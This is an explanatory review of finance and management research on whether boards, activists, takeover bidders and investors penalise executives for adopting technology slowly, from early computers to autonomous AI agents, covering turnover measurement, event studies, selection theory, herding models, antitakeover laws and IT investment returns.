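# Do boards and investors punish executives who slow technology adoption? The evidence from computers to AI agents

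## How executives are punished and how researchers measure it

The shareholders of a listed company elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets their pay and decides when to replace them. The chief executive decides how soon the company adopts a new technology. Some companies bought computers or automated their trading years before their rivals. A company that adopts later than others in its industry, or invests less, is a technology laggard. Researchers in finance and management have written a great deal about why some companies lag and why chief executives lose their jobs, but much less about whether boards and investors punish executives for adopting technology slowly.

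Hunt (2026) reported in *London becomes activist capital of Europe as investors pressure firms over AI* that investors were pressing companies over their AI plans by mid-2026. Companies now have to decide how much work to give to autonomous AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks and act in other systems without a person approving each step. Here, cautious deployment means delaying such agents, limiting what they may do, or keeping human approval over their actions. If investors treat caution as slowness and punish it, executives have a reason to abandon it whatever its merits.

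### Who can punish a chief executive

The board has the most direct power over executives because it can dismiss them. But some chief executives are hard to remove because they control many of the shareholder votes or also chair the board. Researchers call this protection entrenchment.

Large shareholders can sell their shares, complain in private or vote against directors, but the vote is weaker than it looks. Fos (2013), in *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests*, explains that most US companies then elected directors by plurality. If nobody ran against the board's candidates, shareholders could only withhold their votes, and a director could keep the seat with just a few votes in favor. In a proxy contest, a dissatisfied investor nominates rival candidates, which gives shareholders a choice.

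Activist investors, often hedge funds, start most of these contests. They buy a stake to change a company's strategy, board or management. *Recent advances in research on hedge fund activism* (Brav, Jiang and Kim, 2015) covers 2,624 US campaigns from 1994 to 2011. At the time, investors who passed 5% of a company's shares and meant to influence control had ten days to disclose it. The median first stake was only 6.4%, so activists needed the support of other shareholders. In about 43% of cases, they held regular talks with management. More hostile tactics included public criticism, threats, proxy contests, lawsuits and takeover bids.

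A bidder goes further, buying the whole company and installing its own managers. Activists sometimes bring in the bidder. Of the campaigns that Brav and his coauthors reviewed, 15.2% demanded a sale of the company, and Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026) describes a surge in merger-focused campaigns in the first half of 2026.

The final influence on executives is their labor market, meaning the other companies that might hire them. It affects executives even before they lose a job, because they think about how their decisions will look to current and future employers. Economists call this effect career concerns. Auburn University's *Firing a CEO affects behavior of competitors* argues that when one company fires its chief executive, other chief executives in the industry fear for their own jobs and change how much risk their companies take.

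### What the penalties cost

Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a finance professor, used Danish tax records to follow the chief executives who left listed companies between 1990 and 2021. According to Copenhagen Business School's *What it costs being dismissed as CEO*, the income of those whom boards dismissed fell by 40% on average over the next five years, compared with about five or six percent for ordinary employees after a dismissal. Fewer than one in five of the dismissed executives regained their old salary, and very few went on to lead another listed company. Copenhagen Business School also reports that the loss was larger where the company had performed poorly, so later employers probably consider the company's results as well as the dismissal.

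Boards can use severance pay to reduce an executive's financial loss from dismissal. In *Golden Handshakes*, a study of 179 departing chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, more than half received severance, and the average package was worth $5.4 million. Boards granted most of the severance without a contract requiring it. A count of dismissals therefore does not distinguish ruinous exits from comfortable ones.

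Short of dismissing an executive, a board can restrain their pay or tie it more closely to results. Brav and colleagues report that both tend to happen after an activist investor arrives, and that turnover among chief executives roughly doubles. Executives who own shares also lose money when the share price falls, even if nobody intended a penalty. In the extreme case of bankruptcy, the median chief executive who stayed until the filing lost $11 million in equity, according to *How Costly is Corporate Bankruptcy for the CEO?*

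Researchers disagree about whether a poor vote hurts a director who keeps the seat. Fos, relying on earlier research, thought that low votes in uncontested elections did not harm directors' reputations. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2016), in *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, found that dissenting votes do have bad consequences for directors. Their opening example is Hewlett-Packard, where every director won a majority, but two resigned and a third stepped down as chair. The identity of the dissenters may also matter. *All shareholder votes are not created equal* (2025) points out that votes are not anonymous, and managers may respond to some shareholders more than to others.

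Contested board elections do clearer damage to directors' careers. In Fos's draft figures for all US proxy contests from 1996 to 2010, directors of targeted companies lost more than 30% of their other directorships within five years, which meant more than $1.9 million in lost income before retirement for the median director. Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014) confirmed in the published version, *Shareholder democracy in play*, that directors also lost seats at companies no activist had targeted. Independent directors lost more seats than company insiders did, so the averages may overstate the harm to a chief executive.

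### What counts as a dismissal

Companies do not have to reveal why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. Researchers who want to count forced turnover, meaning departures that they classify as dismissals, have to infer it. The most widely used procedure comes from the economist Robert Parrino, and Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, set out its steps:

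1. A departure is forced if the press reports that the board fired or ousted the executive, or that the executive left under pressure or over policy differences.
2. Any other departure before the age of 60 is also forced if the stated reason is something other than death, poor health or a new job, or if the executive retires with less than six months' notice.
3. Researchers reverse the second step if the press gives a convincing personal or business reason unrelated to the company, or if the executive stays on as chairman.

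Such rules can misclassify departures. Donald Peterson stepped down as head of the telecommunications company Avaya in July 2006, aged 57, as quarterly profit fell to $44 million from $194 million a year earlier. He remained chairman for about two more months, and one research dataset recorded his departure as voluntary. In *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) think the board forced him out. When they compared their own records with three datasets behind published papers, the sources disagreed about dismissals 10 to 25% of the time, and the correlations between them were only 0.43 to 0.62.

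Their coding scheme sorts departures into eight categories, and the one for dismissal over job performance combines "innovation weaknesses" with poor financial results and deficient leadership. Researchers therefore cannot use the codes alone to count executives who lost their jobs for being slow to adopt technology. They would have to reread the accounts of each departure, which the database supplies.

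Commercial measures have a different flaw. The data firm exechange's Push-out Score, described in *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, rates how likely it is that a departure was involuntary. One of its nine criteria is a weak share price, so using the score to test whether boards dismiss executives for poor performance would be partly circular.

Jenter and Lewellen avoid guessing at motives by defining performance-induced turnover as departures that would not have happened if the company had performed well, whoever made the decision. This includes an executive who retires early because results are bad, but not one the board fires over a personal scandal.

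### Three ways to measure a penalty

An event study measures what investors made of an announcement. The researcher first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, typically from the months before the event, and then subtracts that normal return from the actual one. What remains is the abnormal return. In the version that MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, calls the market model:

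abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share responds to the market. Suppose a retailer with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 announces that it will postpone an AI system, and its shares fall 3% on a day when the market rises 1%. The normal return would have been 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4.2%, a loss of $420 million for a company worth $10 billion.

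The method captures only the part of the news that investors had not expected. If a delay takes 8% off a company's value and investors already thought it 75% likely, the value will have fallen about 6% before the announcement, and the study will find only the remaining 2%. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, consider results over a few days quite reliable, but warn that results over a year or more "require extreme caution". Companies announce when they adopt a technology but rarely when they don't, so researchers studying laggards often have no date to examine. A fall in the share price also measures only the company's loss of value, and does not show whether the executive's job was at risk.

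To study the job itself, researchers use a regression that predicts turnover from performance. Jenter and Lewellen ranked US companies by relative performance, in this case their share returns over three years compared with their industry's. In the worst tenth, the estimated chance that the chief executive left in a given year was 18.73%. In the best tenth it was 7.69%, which they treat as the rate of departures that would happen anyway. The rate of performance-induced turnover in the worst tenth is then

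(18.73 − 7.69) / (100 − 7.69) = 12%

where the denominator allows for executives who would have left for both reasons in the same year. To ask about slowness, a researcher would add a measure of late adoption to the regression and see whether it predicts departures among companies with the same results. The weak point is "the same results". Directors have information that no outsider has, and share returns capture it only roughly. If late adopters are also worse managed in ways that returns miss, the regression will blame lateness for what the board saw as bad management.

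The third method compares companies before and after an event, such as an activist's arrival, with similar companies that did not experience it. Suppose yearly turnover among chief executives rises from 10% to 20% at the targeted companies and from 10% to 12% at the similar ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 10 percentage points minus 2, or 8 points. Many real comparisons are simpler and look only at what happened after the event. Brav and colleagues report that targeted companies sold about 23% of their plants in the three years after an activist intervened, compared with 13% at companies that activists did not target. They caution that such figures do not prove cause, because activists pick companies that already differ from the rest. Statisticians call this problem selection bias, and it can be called targeting bias when activists do the selecting.

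### Telling slowness from poor results

Late adoption and poor results tend to occur together. Late adoption can lower profits, low profits can delay adoption by leaving a company without money to invest, and a weak manager may cause both. When a board then dismisses the chief executive, researchers cannot tell from the dismissal alone whether it was punishing late adoption or poor results.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose boards ignore technology, and each year 18% of chief executives with weak results leave, compared with 8% of those with good results. If 70 of 100 slow companies have weak results, but only 30 of 100 fast ones do, the slow companies lose 15 chief executives a year and the fast ones lose 11. Boards appear to punish slowness, but the difference comes entirely from the slow companies' weaker results.

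Comparing only companies with equal results would remove the gap in this example, but it can also hide some of the pressure to adopt quickly. If slowness lowers profits and low profits end careers, an executive feels pressure to hurry even if the board never mentions technology. The comparison isolates the additional penalty for slowness, which an executive faces even when caution has not yet hurt the company's results. This penalty is arguably the more important of the two for cautious deployment, because good results would not protect an executive from it.

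The ideal test would use companies with equal profits and equally able managers that differ only in how fast they adopted a technology, for some accidental reason such as a supplier's delivery schedule. Researchers could then compare executives' dismissals, pay and later careers. Even then, investors might value the slow companies less because they expected lower future profits, and researchers would have to judge whether that was a penalty for slowness or an ordinary forecast.

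No known study has done this for technology, but Fos uses nearly the right design on a related question. More than half of the boards were staggered, so only some directors stood for election each year, on a schedule fixed in advance. When a proxy contest took place at one of these companies, some directors were up for election and others were not. Those up for election lost an average of 0.65 other directorships, compared with 0.44 for those who were not. Company performance cannot explain that gap, because both groups served at the same companies.

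Without such a test, it helps to sort cases by speed and outcome:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow adoption** | Waiting cost little, or spared the company an expensive failure. A dismissal here would be the best evidence that boards punish slowness itself. | The company fell behind and earned less. A dismissal may be for the delay, for the results or for both. |
| **Fast adoption** | The technology paid off. These executives are the benchmark for those who were slow and also did well. | The technology failed or cost more than it returned. A dismissal here means that speed did not protect the executive. |

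Most stories about punished laggards involve executives who adopted a technology slowly and then had bad results, and these cases are the hardest to interpret. It is more useful to compare slow and fast adopters whose results were equally bad. If boards dismiss the slow adopters more often, then speed matters to them.

Punishment is not always a mistake, because caution can help or hurt shareholders. Imagine a company that requires human approval for every payment its AI agents make, which costs $2 million a year in lost time. If the approvals prevent a one-in-twenty yearly chance of a $100 million loss, they save $5 million a year on average, and shareholders should want them. If the chance is one in a hundred, they save $1 million a year on average, and the board is right to object, leaving aside any harm to people outside the company. Directors will seldom know which chance their company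 faces. Even if it is one in twenty, there would have been no loss in nineteen years out of twenty without the approvals, and in those years the accounts show only the $2 million cost.

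## Market selection and the takeover threat, 1950 to 2003

Competition may determine whether a cautious company survives, even if its directors cannot tell whether caution is worth its cost. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets favor profitable companies even if the people running them do not know why they are profitable. Economists came to treat this as a kind of natural selection. Selection pressure is the tendency of markets, owners and boards to replace companies, strategies or executives that earn less than their rivals.

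### Selection without intention

Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where travelers will still be moving, even though none of them chose the road for that reason. If the gas stations move to another road, different travelers will keep going, even though no one has switched roads.

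Companies survive by making profits, and to do that they only have to be better than their actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A company that is slow to adopt a technology is therefore safe as long as its rivals are slow too.

Survival is also weak evidence of good judgment. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An observer who met only those pairs might credit the leaders with skill. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts.

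This puts a cautious company at a disadvantage. If human approvals prevent a one-in-twenty yearly chance of a large loss, 77% of the rivals that skip them would still go five years without such a loss, and would look better run.

Alchian thought that managers copy whatever successful companies seem to have in common rather than acting at random. They do so partly because copying spares them from decisions that would be "inexcusable" if they turned out wrong. People who depart from custom become known as innovators if they succeed and as "reckless violators of tried-and-true rules" if they fail, though the two groups may have reasoned equally well. On this account, an executive's reputation depends on the outcome and on what other companies were doing, and adopting early can damage it as easily as adopting late.

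Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in a 1953 essay on economic method. Friedman argued that companies behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns, because those that stray too far from doing so lose resources and those that come close have the money to expand. The essay compared this to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each one were seeking the most sunlight, though they do so without intention. Alchian had claimed only that companies with positive profits survive, which leaves room for a great deal of inefficiency. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) describes how both sides of the later debate have nevertheless claimed Alchian as an ally.

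### How long selection takes

The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in a doctoral thesis completed in 1964. He built simple models of an industry and found that the result depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, as he recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter 2016). For the claim to hold, companies must keep their habits. If a company's methods change from year to year, its profit this year is a poor guide to how well it will do next year, and the market can't reliably select better methods. Profitable companies must also grow at the expense of the others, and someone must already have tried the better method.

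Winter and Richard Nelson then built an alternative theory, set out in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In it, companies follow routines, meaning established ways of producing, investing and looking for improvements. In one of their simulations, a company looks for a better technique only if its gross return on capital falls below 16%. Above that level it keeps its current technique, even if a much better one exists. Competition in such a model removes companies that do badly, but any routine that is good enough survives.

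Market selection can also be very slow. If companies with a new technology grew 5% a year, companies with the old one grew 3%, and each group started with half the market, the first group would need about 114 years to reach a 90% share. Even if it grew 13% a year, it would need about 24 years, far longer than most chief executives serve.

Jacobides and Winter (2009), in *Survival of the Reckless*, complain that economists who invoke natural selection usually ignore how rarely a short spell of poor profits decides a company's fate. They cite General Motors, a large company that did noticeably badly for a long time but survived. Their main subject is the US mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, where lenders took extraordinary risks and passed the "market test" comfortably until the losses arrived. Richard Fuld, the head of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, reportedly held on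 to 10 million shares until the bank collapsed and lost about $1 billion. The penalty for recklessness came too late to deter anyone during the boom. Stiglitz (2010), in *Evolutionary Theory and the Current Economic Crisis*, likewise argues that the crisis discredited the belief that unguided selection leads to efficiency.

One crisis is enough to show that a few profitable years do not prove a strategy sound, although a board assumes they do when it compares its own cautious executive with a bolder rival. It cannot establish how often markets reward recklessness.

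### Takeovers as a quicker method

A takeover can remove an executive in months. Michael Jensen, a finance professor, made the best-known case that the takeovers of the 1980s were useful in this way. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want that money back, but managers would rather spend it because a larger company brings them more power and often more pay.

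Jensen's main example was the oil industry. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies had plenty of cash and kept spending it on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital, or on unrelated businesses such as retailing. Bidders bought some of these companies and cut the spending. Jensen estimated that shareholders gained a total of more than $17 billion from the mergers of Gulf with Chevron, Getty with Texaco, and Conoco with DuPont.

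Jensen brought technology into the argument in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993). New technology often makes existing factories unnecessary. Radial tires lasted three to five times as long as the older design, so the world needed fewer tires and tire plants. Some plants had to close, and Jensen thought managers and boards would put it off until a crisis or a bidder forced them. By 1993 new state laws and court decisions had made hostile bids much harder, which Jensen considered a serious mistake.

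Jensen's theory is only partly about punishing companies that are slow to adopt technology. The executives he describes are slow to shrink their companies, and many spend too much on new equipment. General Motors was the leading case. During the 1980s, its spending on research and capital equipment exceeded its depreciation by about $67 billion, far more than it would have cost to buy Toyota and Honda together. A bidder who followed Jensen's advice would have removed GM's management for investing heavily and badly. The threat of takeover could therefore punish a company for building an expensive modern plant as well as for keeping an obsolete one.

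The evidence on who lost their jobs fits Jensen's account fairly well. Kenneth Martin and John McConnell, in *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover* (1991), found that top managers left much more often after a takeover, and that the companies whose managers left had been doing worse than others in their industries. Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control* (1989), found that boards tended to replace executives whose companies trailed their industry, whereas hostile bidders were more active where the whole industry was in trouble. This makes sense if directors judge an executive mainly by relative performance, because a company that adopts technology late doesn't stand out when its competitors are late too. But both studies measured poor results, and neither separated executives who had been slow with technology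 from those who had failed in some other way.

### Why executives copy, wait or hurry

Four economic models describe how career concerns and share prices could distort an executive's decisions, and between them they predict both haste and delay.

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (written in 1982 and republished in 1999) starts from a manager whose ability nobody knows, including the manager. Each year's result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the result, subtract the effort they expect, and revise their estimate of the manager's ability:

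new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − expected effort − old estimate)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when employers know little about the manager or when luck matters little. For example, if the old estimate is 10, expected effort is 2, the result is 16 and w is 0.25, the new estimate is 11. Managers work harder to raise the result, especially early in their careers, when w is high. Employers allow for this effort, so a manager who eased off would look less able.

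In Holmström's model, managers work too hard to look good but avoid investments that would test their judgment. If the estimate of a manager's ability, say 10, is fair, a new project is as likely to lower it as to raise it, and the average change is zero. A manager whose pay follows the estimate therefore gets more risk from the project but no higher expected pay. A risk-averse manager will turn it down even if shareholders would profit.

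David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), added a second manager who sees what the first one chose. They assumed that talented managers tend to read the same evidence and so make the same mistakes, while untalented managers follow noise and make unrelated ones. Outsiders who see two managers make the same choice therefore have some reason to think both are talented.

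Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Assume that half of all managers are talented, that talented managers share one reading of the evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and that the others toss a coin. Success and failure are equally likely beforehand. If outsiders assume that each manager followed their own judgment, they will put the chance that a given manager is talented at:

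| | The other manager chose the same | The other manager chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| **The choice was right** | 65% | 53% |
| **The choice was wrong** | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong along with the other manager does little damage, because the estimated chance that the manager is talented stays close to its starting value of 50%, but being wrong alone ruins the manager's reputation. Being right alone also earns less credit than being right with everyone else, so a manager does better by copying even when their own evidence points the other way. This result depends on the assumption that talented managers tend to make the same mistakes. If they made mistakes independently, a wrong choice would lower the estimate to 29% whatever the other manager had done.

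Jeffrey Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) explains why managers might refuse a new method that is clearly better. When most companies use the standard method, a board can judge its manager accurately by comparing them with many others. A manager who uses a new method has few comparable rivals, so luck has more influence on the board's judgment.

In a simplified version of Zwiebel's model, the board dismisses any manager whose score falls below zero. With the standard method, an average manager has an expected score of 5, and chance typically moves the score by 4 points either way (one standard deviation). The new method adds 1 point to the expected score but doubles the spread to 8. It would raise the average manager's risk of dismissal from 11% to 23%, so this manager will stay with the standard method. A weak manager with an expected score of −5 should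 gamble on the new method, because it would cut the risk from 89% to 69%. A star with an expected score of 20 is safe either way and can adopt the new method. The model therefore predicts that early adopters include both the best and the worst managers, which would make it hard for investors to learn much from early adoption itself.

The last model, from Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), concerns managers who care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run value. They can raise this year's earnings in ways investors cannot see, such as skipping maintenance or training. If a company's true earnings are $100 million and investors expect it to inflate them by $5 million, they correctly infer $100 million when it reports $105 million. If the manager stops inflating and reports $100 million, investors infer $95 million and the share price falls. The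 manager therefore keeps inflating earnings by $5 million every year, even though this does not fool investors and even if it costs the company $6 million later.

All four models can produce either a rush to adopt or a delay, depending on the circumstances:

| Model | The executive hurries if | The executive delays if |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmström** | Work on the technology will soon improve results, and employers are still forming their opinion | The project would mainly test the executive's judgment |
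| **Scharfstein and Stein** | Rivals have already adopted | Rivals are waiting |
| **Zwiebel** | The new method has become the standard, or the executive is already likely to be dismissed | The old method is still the standard and the executive's standing is average |
| **Stein** | The technology cuts costs this year and its risks come later | The costs come this year and the benefits later |

Most of these entries are predictions drawn from the models, and the original papers did not test them on technology. A rush into computers or AI agents is evidence of herding only if executives ignored their own information, which outsiders rarely see. The models also predict that an average manager who at first resists a new method will hurry to adopt it once most of the industry has, because results under the old method are then hard to compare with those of other firms.

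In all of these models, employers and investors draw reasonable conclusions from what they can see, and nobody has to punish slowness deliberately. Even if a board sincerely wanted its chief executive to be careful, the executive might still copy rivals unless other employers came to judge caution the same way.

### What happened when states weakened the threat

Jensen's view implies that executives who no longer feared a takeover would become slack, while Stein's implies that they could worry less about the current share price and invest more for the long run. Economists were able to test these predictions because 30 US states passed business combination laws between 1985 and 1991. These laws stopped a bidder who bought a large stake in a company from merging with it or selling its assets for several years, unless the board had agreed. That made hostile bids harder to finance, because bidders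 often planned to repay their loans by selling parts of the company.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws and Census Bureau records of individual manufacturing plants to study what managers do when they feel safer. Each law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their plants are. A factory in Ohio might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware, and the factory next door to a company incorporated in a state without such a law. Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare the two before and after Delaware passed its law. A local recession would affect both factories, so it could not explain a difference between them.

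After the laws passed, protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old plants and built fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier study of data on whole companies, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?* (1999), estimated the wage increase at 1 to 2%, or about $500 per worker a year.

Jensen would have expected the fall in plant closures, but the fall in new plants fits less well with his view that unsupervised managers build too much. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life, avoiding the fights that come with closing a plant and the trouble of opening another. Protection from takeovers also did not lead to a surge in long-term building, as a simple reading of Stein might suggest it would, but the plant data do not test his model properly. The model is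 about spending that investors cannot observe, and a new factory is easy to see.

This is the most relevant result on technology laggards in the early research. New plants usually contain newer equipment, so a company that neither closes old plants nor builds new ones is probably modernizing slowly. But Bertrand and Mullainathan did not measure the age of the technology or follow what happened to the executives. Their evidence shows how managers behaved when the takeover threat receded. That managers had moved faster because of the threat can only be inferred. The fall in productivity suggests that the slower pace hurt shareholders and was not a wise precaution, at least in manufacturing at that time. Whether takeover defenses help or hurt innovation as measured by patents is a separate dispute.

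Competition seems to discipline managers in much the same way as the threat of takeover. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), grouped companies by the concentration of their industries, measured as the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. This sum is 0.25 for an industry of four equal companies and 0.01 for one of a hundred. In concentrated industries, operating performance fell significantly after the anti-takeover laws passed, while wages, input costs and overheads rose. Giroud and Mueller found no significant effect in competitive industries. Share prices followed the same pattern when newspapers first reported on the laws.

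Takeover protection alone would therefore give an executive in a competitive industry little freedom to adopt technology slowly, because rivals could still take the company's customers. This partly supports Alchian after all, although the comparison does not show whether competition works by eliminating slack companies or by frightening their managers into running them better.

All of this research assumes that the laws changed how safe executives were from takeovers. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry challenged that assumption in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018). States had also passed other kinds of antitakeover law, and many companies already had their own defenses. The most powerful was the poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder's stake passes a set limit, making the bid prohibitively expensive. Delaware's supreme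 court upheld the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. A company that was already well protected gained little from another law, and later court decisions changed how much protection any of the laws gave.

Some companies had also asked for the antitakeover laws. Minnesota's legislature met in special session in 1987 after the retailer Dayton Hudson appealed for help against a bidder. Such a company's later results may reflect whatever had attracted the bidder, not just the effect of the law. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined nine earlier studies, each on a different outcome, and found that the conclusions changed substantially once they accounted for these complications.

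In *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (2017), Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined hostile bids from 1965 to 2014 and found that business combination laws had no discernible effect on the number of bids. Managers may still have felt safer, and that alone could have led them to close and build fewer plants. But if the laws did not reduce the threat of takeover, something else might have caused the slowdown.

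## Computerization and the stock market, 1987 to 2006

Bertrand and Mullainathan could count new factories but could not see how modern the equipment inside them was. Investment in computers was easier to track because companies announced their large computer projects and economists could estimate how much computer equipment each company owned. Researchers used both kinds of data to study whether investors rewarded spending on information technology (IT). Some of their results are also relevant to companies that held back.

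### Announcements of computer projects

In an early event study, *The Impact of Information Technology Investment Announcements on the Market Value of the Firm*, Dos Santos, Peffers and Mauer (1993) examined 97 IT investments by financial and manufacturing companies between 1981 and 1988. They found no abnormal return on average, overall or in either industry, and concluded that the typical investment was worth what it cost. Innovative projects did raise the company's value, but follow-up projects did not.

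*A Reexamination of IT Investment and the Market Value of the Firm* (Im, Dow and Grover, 2001) extended the work to 238 companies. Share prices reacted more favorably to IT investment announcements by smaller companies, and the reactions improved over the years. Im and colleagues took this as a sign that investors were beginning to recognize the less tangible benefits of IT.

The two studies are probably not independent, because the second sample seems to contain the first. Dehning, Richardson and Zmud (2003), in *The Value Relevance of Announcements of Transformational Information Technology Investments*, count 141 announcements that Im's team collected for 1989 to 1996. Adding the first study's 97 gives 238, the size of the second sample. Not everyone agreed that the average return was zero. A conference paper, *The Effects of Firm Characteristics on Investor Reaction to IT Investment Announcements*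 (2001), reported significant abnormal returns when it counted only announcements that the investing companies had made themselves.

Dehning and colleagues pooled these samples with a third and sorted 353 announcements by what the computers were for. Some projects automated human work, some gave managers or employees better information, and some were meant to transform how the company or its industry did business. Four IT scholars then classified each industry in the same way, according to the main role IT played there. Over the three days around an announcement, the average abnormal returns were:

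| Main role of IT in the industry | Project automates | Project informs | Project transforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automating** | −0.4% | −0.7% | 1.1% |
| **Informing** | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| **Transforming** | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Only the last two figures in the bottom row differ reliably from zero. Across all industries, transforming projects earned 1.5%, or $150 million for a company worth $10 billion, and automating projects earned almost nothing. When Dehning and colleagues accounted for these roles, the effects of company size and date that Im's team had reported were no longer significant.

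Dehning and colleagues found no evidence that investors marked down companies whose projects were less ambitious than was normal in their industry, such as a company that only automated its paperwork while its rivals were reinventing the business. They had expected a penalty, but the estimated effect of lagging was slightly positive and too small to distinguish from chance. One group of lagging projects earned 1.7%, though that figure rests on only 12 announcements.

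The study found that investors rewarded projects that led their industry. But it counted every transforming project as "leading", even in industries where transformation was already the norm, so investors may have been rewarding ambitious projects more than early ones. Companies that brought in better information while their industry was still automating were ahead of their rivals, yet their average return was −0.7%.

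This is the closest the announcement studies come to testing whether investors punish technology laggards, but it is a weak test because every company in the sample was investing in something. Companies that bought no computers had nothing to announce, so they are not in the sample.

A zero return on an announcement also doesn't mean a company could safely do without the technology. As Dehning and colleagues explain, rivals can copy most computer systems quickly, and once they do, the system becomes a "competitive necessity" whose benefits go to customers. Suppose a bank is worth $1 billion if it installs cash machines like its rivals, and $900 million if it never does. If investors are sure it will install them, the announcement won't change the share price, but refusing to install them would still cost shareholders 10%.

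But waiting can be better. Suppose a new system costs $10 million and is equally likely to be worth $20 million or nothing. A company that buys it immediately gains nothing on average. If the company instead waits a year to see whether the system works elsewhere, and buys it only if it does, it gains $5 million on average, minus whatever it loses by starting late. Investors who understand this have no reason to punish every delay.

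### Why computers went with so much market value

Announcements show how investors reacted to individual projects. Another approach is to compare the market values of companies with the computers they have already accumulated, using a regression of roughly this form:

market value = a × computer capital + b × other physical capital + c × other assets + other factors

The coefficient *a* estimates how much more a company is worth if it owns one more dollar of computers and the same amount of everything else. If only the hardware mattered, *a* should be close to 1, because any rival could buy the same machines at the same price. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with far more than a dollar of market value.

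Hitt and colleagues' explanation is that the computers are a proxy for assets that accountants do not record. A company that installs a computer system usually has to train its staff and change who does which job and who makes which decisions. They cite earlier research that linked certain organizational practices, combined with IT, to significant productivity gains in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

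Suppose a retailer spends $1 million on computers to manage its inventory and $9 million on training and reorganizing its warehouses. Its accounts record the computers as an asset and the other $9 million as a running cost. If investors value the whole project at what it cost, it adds $10 million to the company's market value but only $1 million to its recorded assets. The regression attributes the full $10 million to the computers, which produces a large coefficient.

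The same arithmetic shows why this finding is consistent with the announcement studies. The retailer gains $10 million in value but spends $10 million to get it. The abnormal return on an announcement measures only the difference, which is zero. Computers could therefore be associated with much market value even though investors did not react, on average, when companies announced purchases.

The zero return understates the disadvantage of a company that adopts technology late. Such a company can buy the same computers as its rival within weeks, but it can't hire a workforce that has spent years learning to use them.

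The coefficient may still overstate the value of computers. Well-managed companies may buy more computers and also be worth more for unrelated reasons, and a stock market boom may overprice companies that are rich in technology. An executive therefore cannot use the regression to estimate how much another dollar of computers would add to a company's value.

### Costs first, benefits later

If most of the cost of computerizing is training and reorganization, an early adopter can look worse than a laggard for years. Suppose the retailer had been earning $20 million a year, as had a rival that buys no computers. The retailer spends its $10 million over two years and, for simplicity, charges all of it against profits. From the third year, the new system adds $4 million a year:

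| Year | Early adopter's profit | Laggard's profit | Early adopter's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $15 million | $20 million | −$5 million |
| **2** | $15 million | $20 million | −$10 million |
| **3** | $24 million | $20 million | −$6 million |
| **4** | $24 million | $20 million | −$2 million |
| **5** | $24 million | $20 million | $2 million |

A board that compared the two chief executives at the end of the second year would prefer the one who had done nothing.

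Delays of this length are realistic. When economists measured growth over five to seven years instead of one, computers' contribution to companies' productivity was up to five times larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *Beyond Computation* (2000), add that many of the benefits are intangible and unusually hard to measure, and argue that computers were raising productivity at individual companies well before national statistics showed the improvement.

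Dehning and colleagues argue that delayed benefits should not matter to a study of share prices, because investors take future profits into account on the day of the announcement. This assumes that investors can estimate those profits, which *Reexamining the Market Value of Information Technology Events* tested on 642 large outsourcing contracts and 1,700 electronic commerce projects. Announcement returns reflected the full value of a project when the technology was mature and the company had to change little else. When a technology is new, however, investors have few earlier successes and failures to learn from. If the project also requires wide changes inside the company, they have to guess whether its managers can carry them out.

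Stein's model, described earlier, predicts trouble under these conditions. Investors can see a large order for computers but not the quality of the training that follows. An executive worried about the current share price could buy the computers and skimp on the training. The company would then look like an early adopter but get few of the benefits, and its disappointing results might persuade other executives that the technology did not work.

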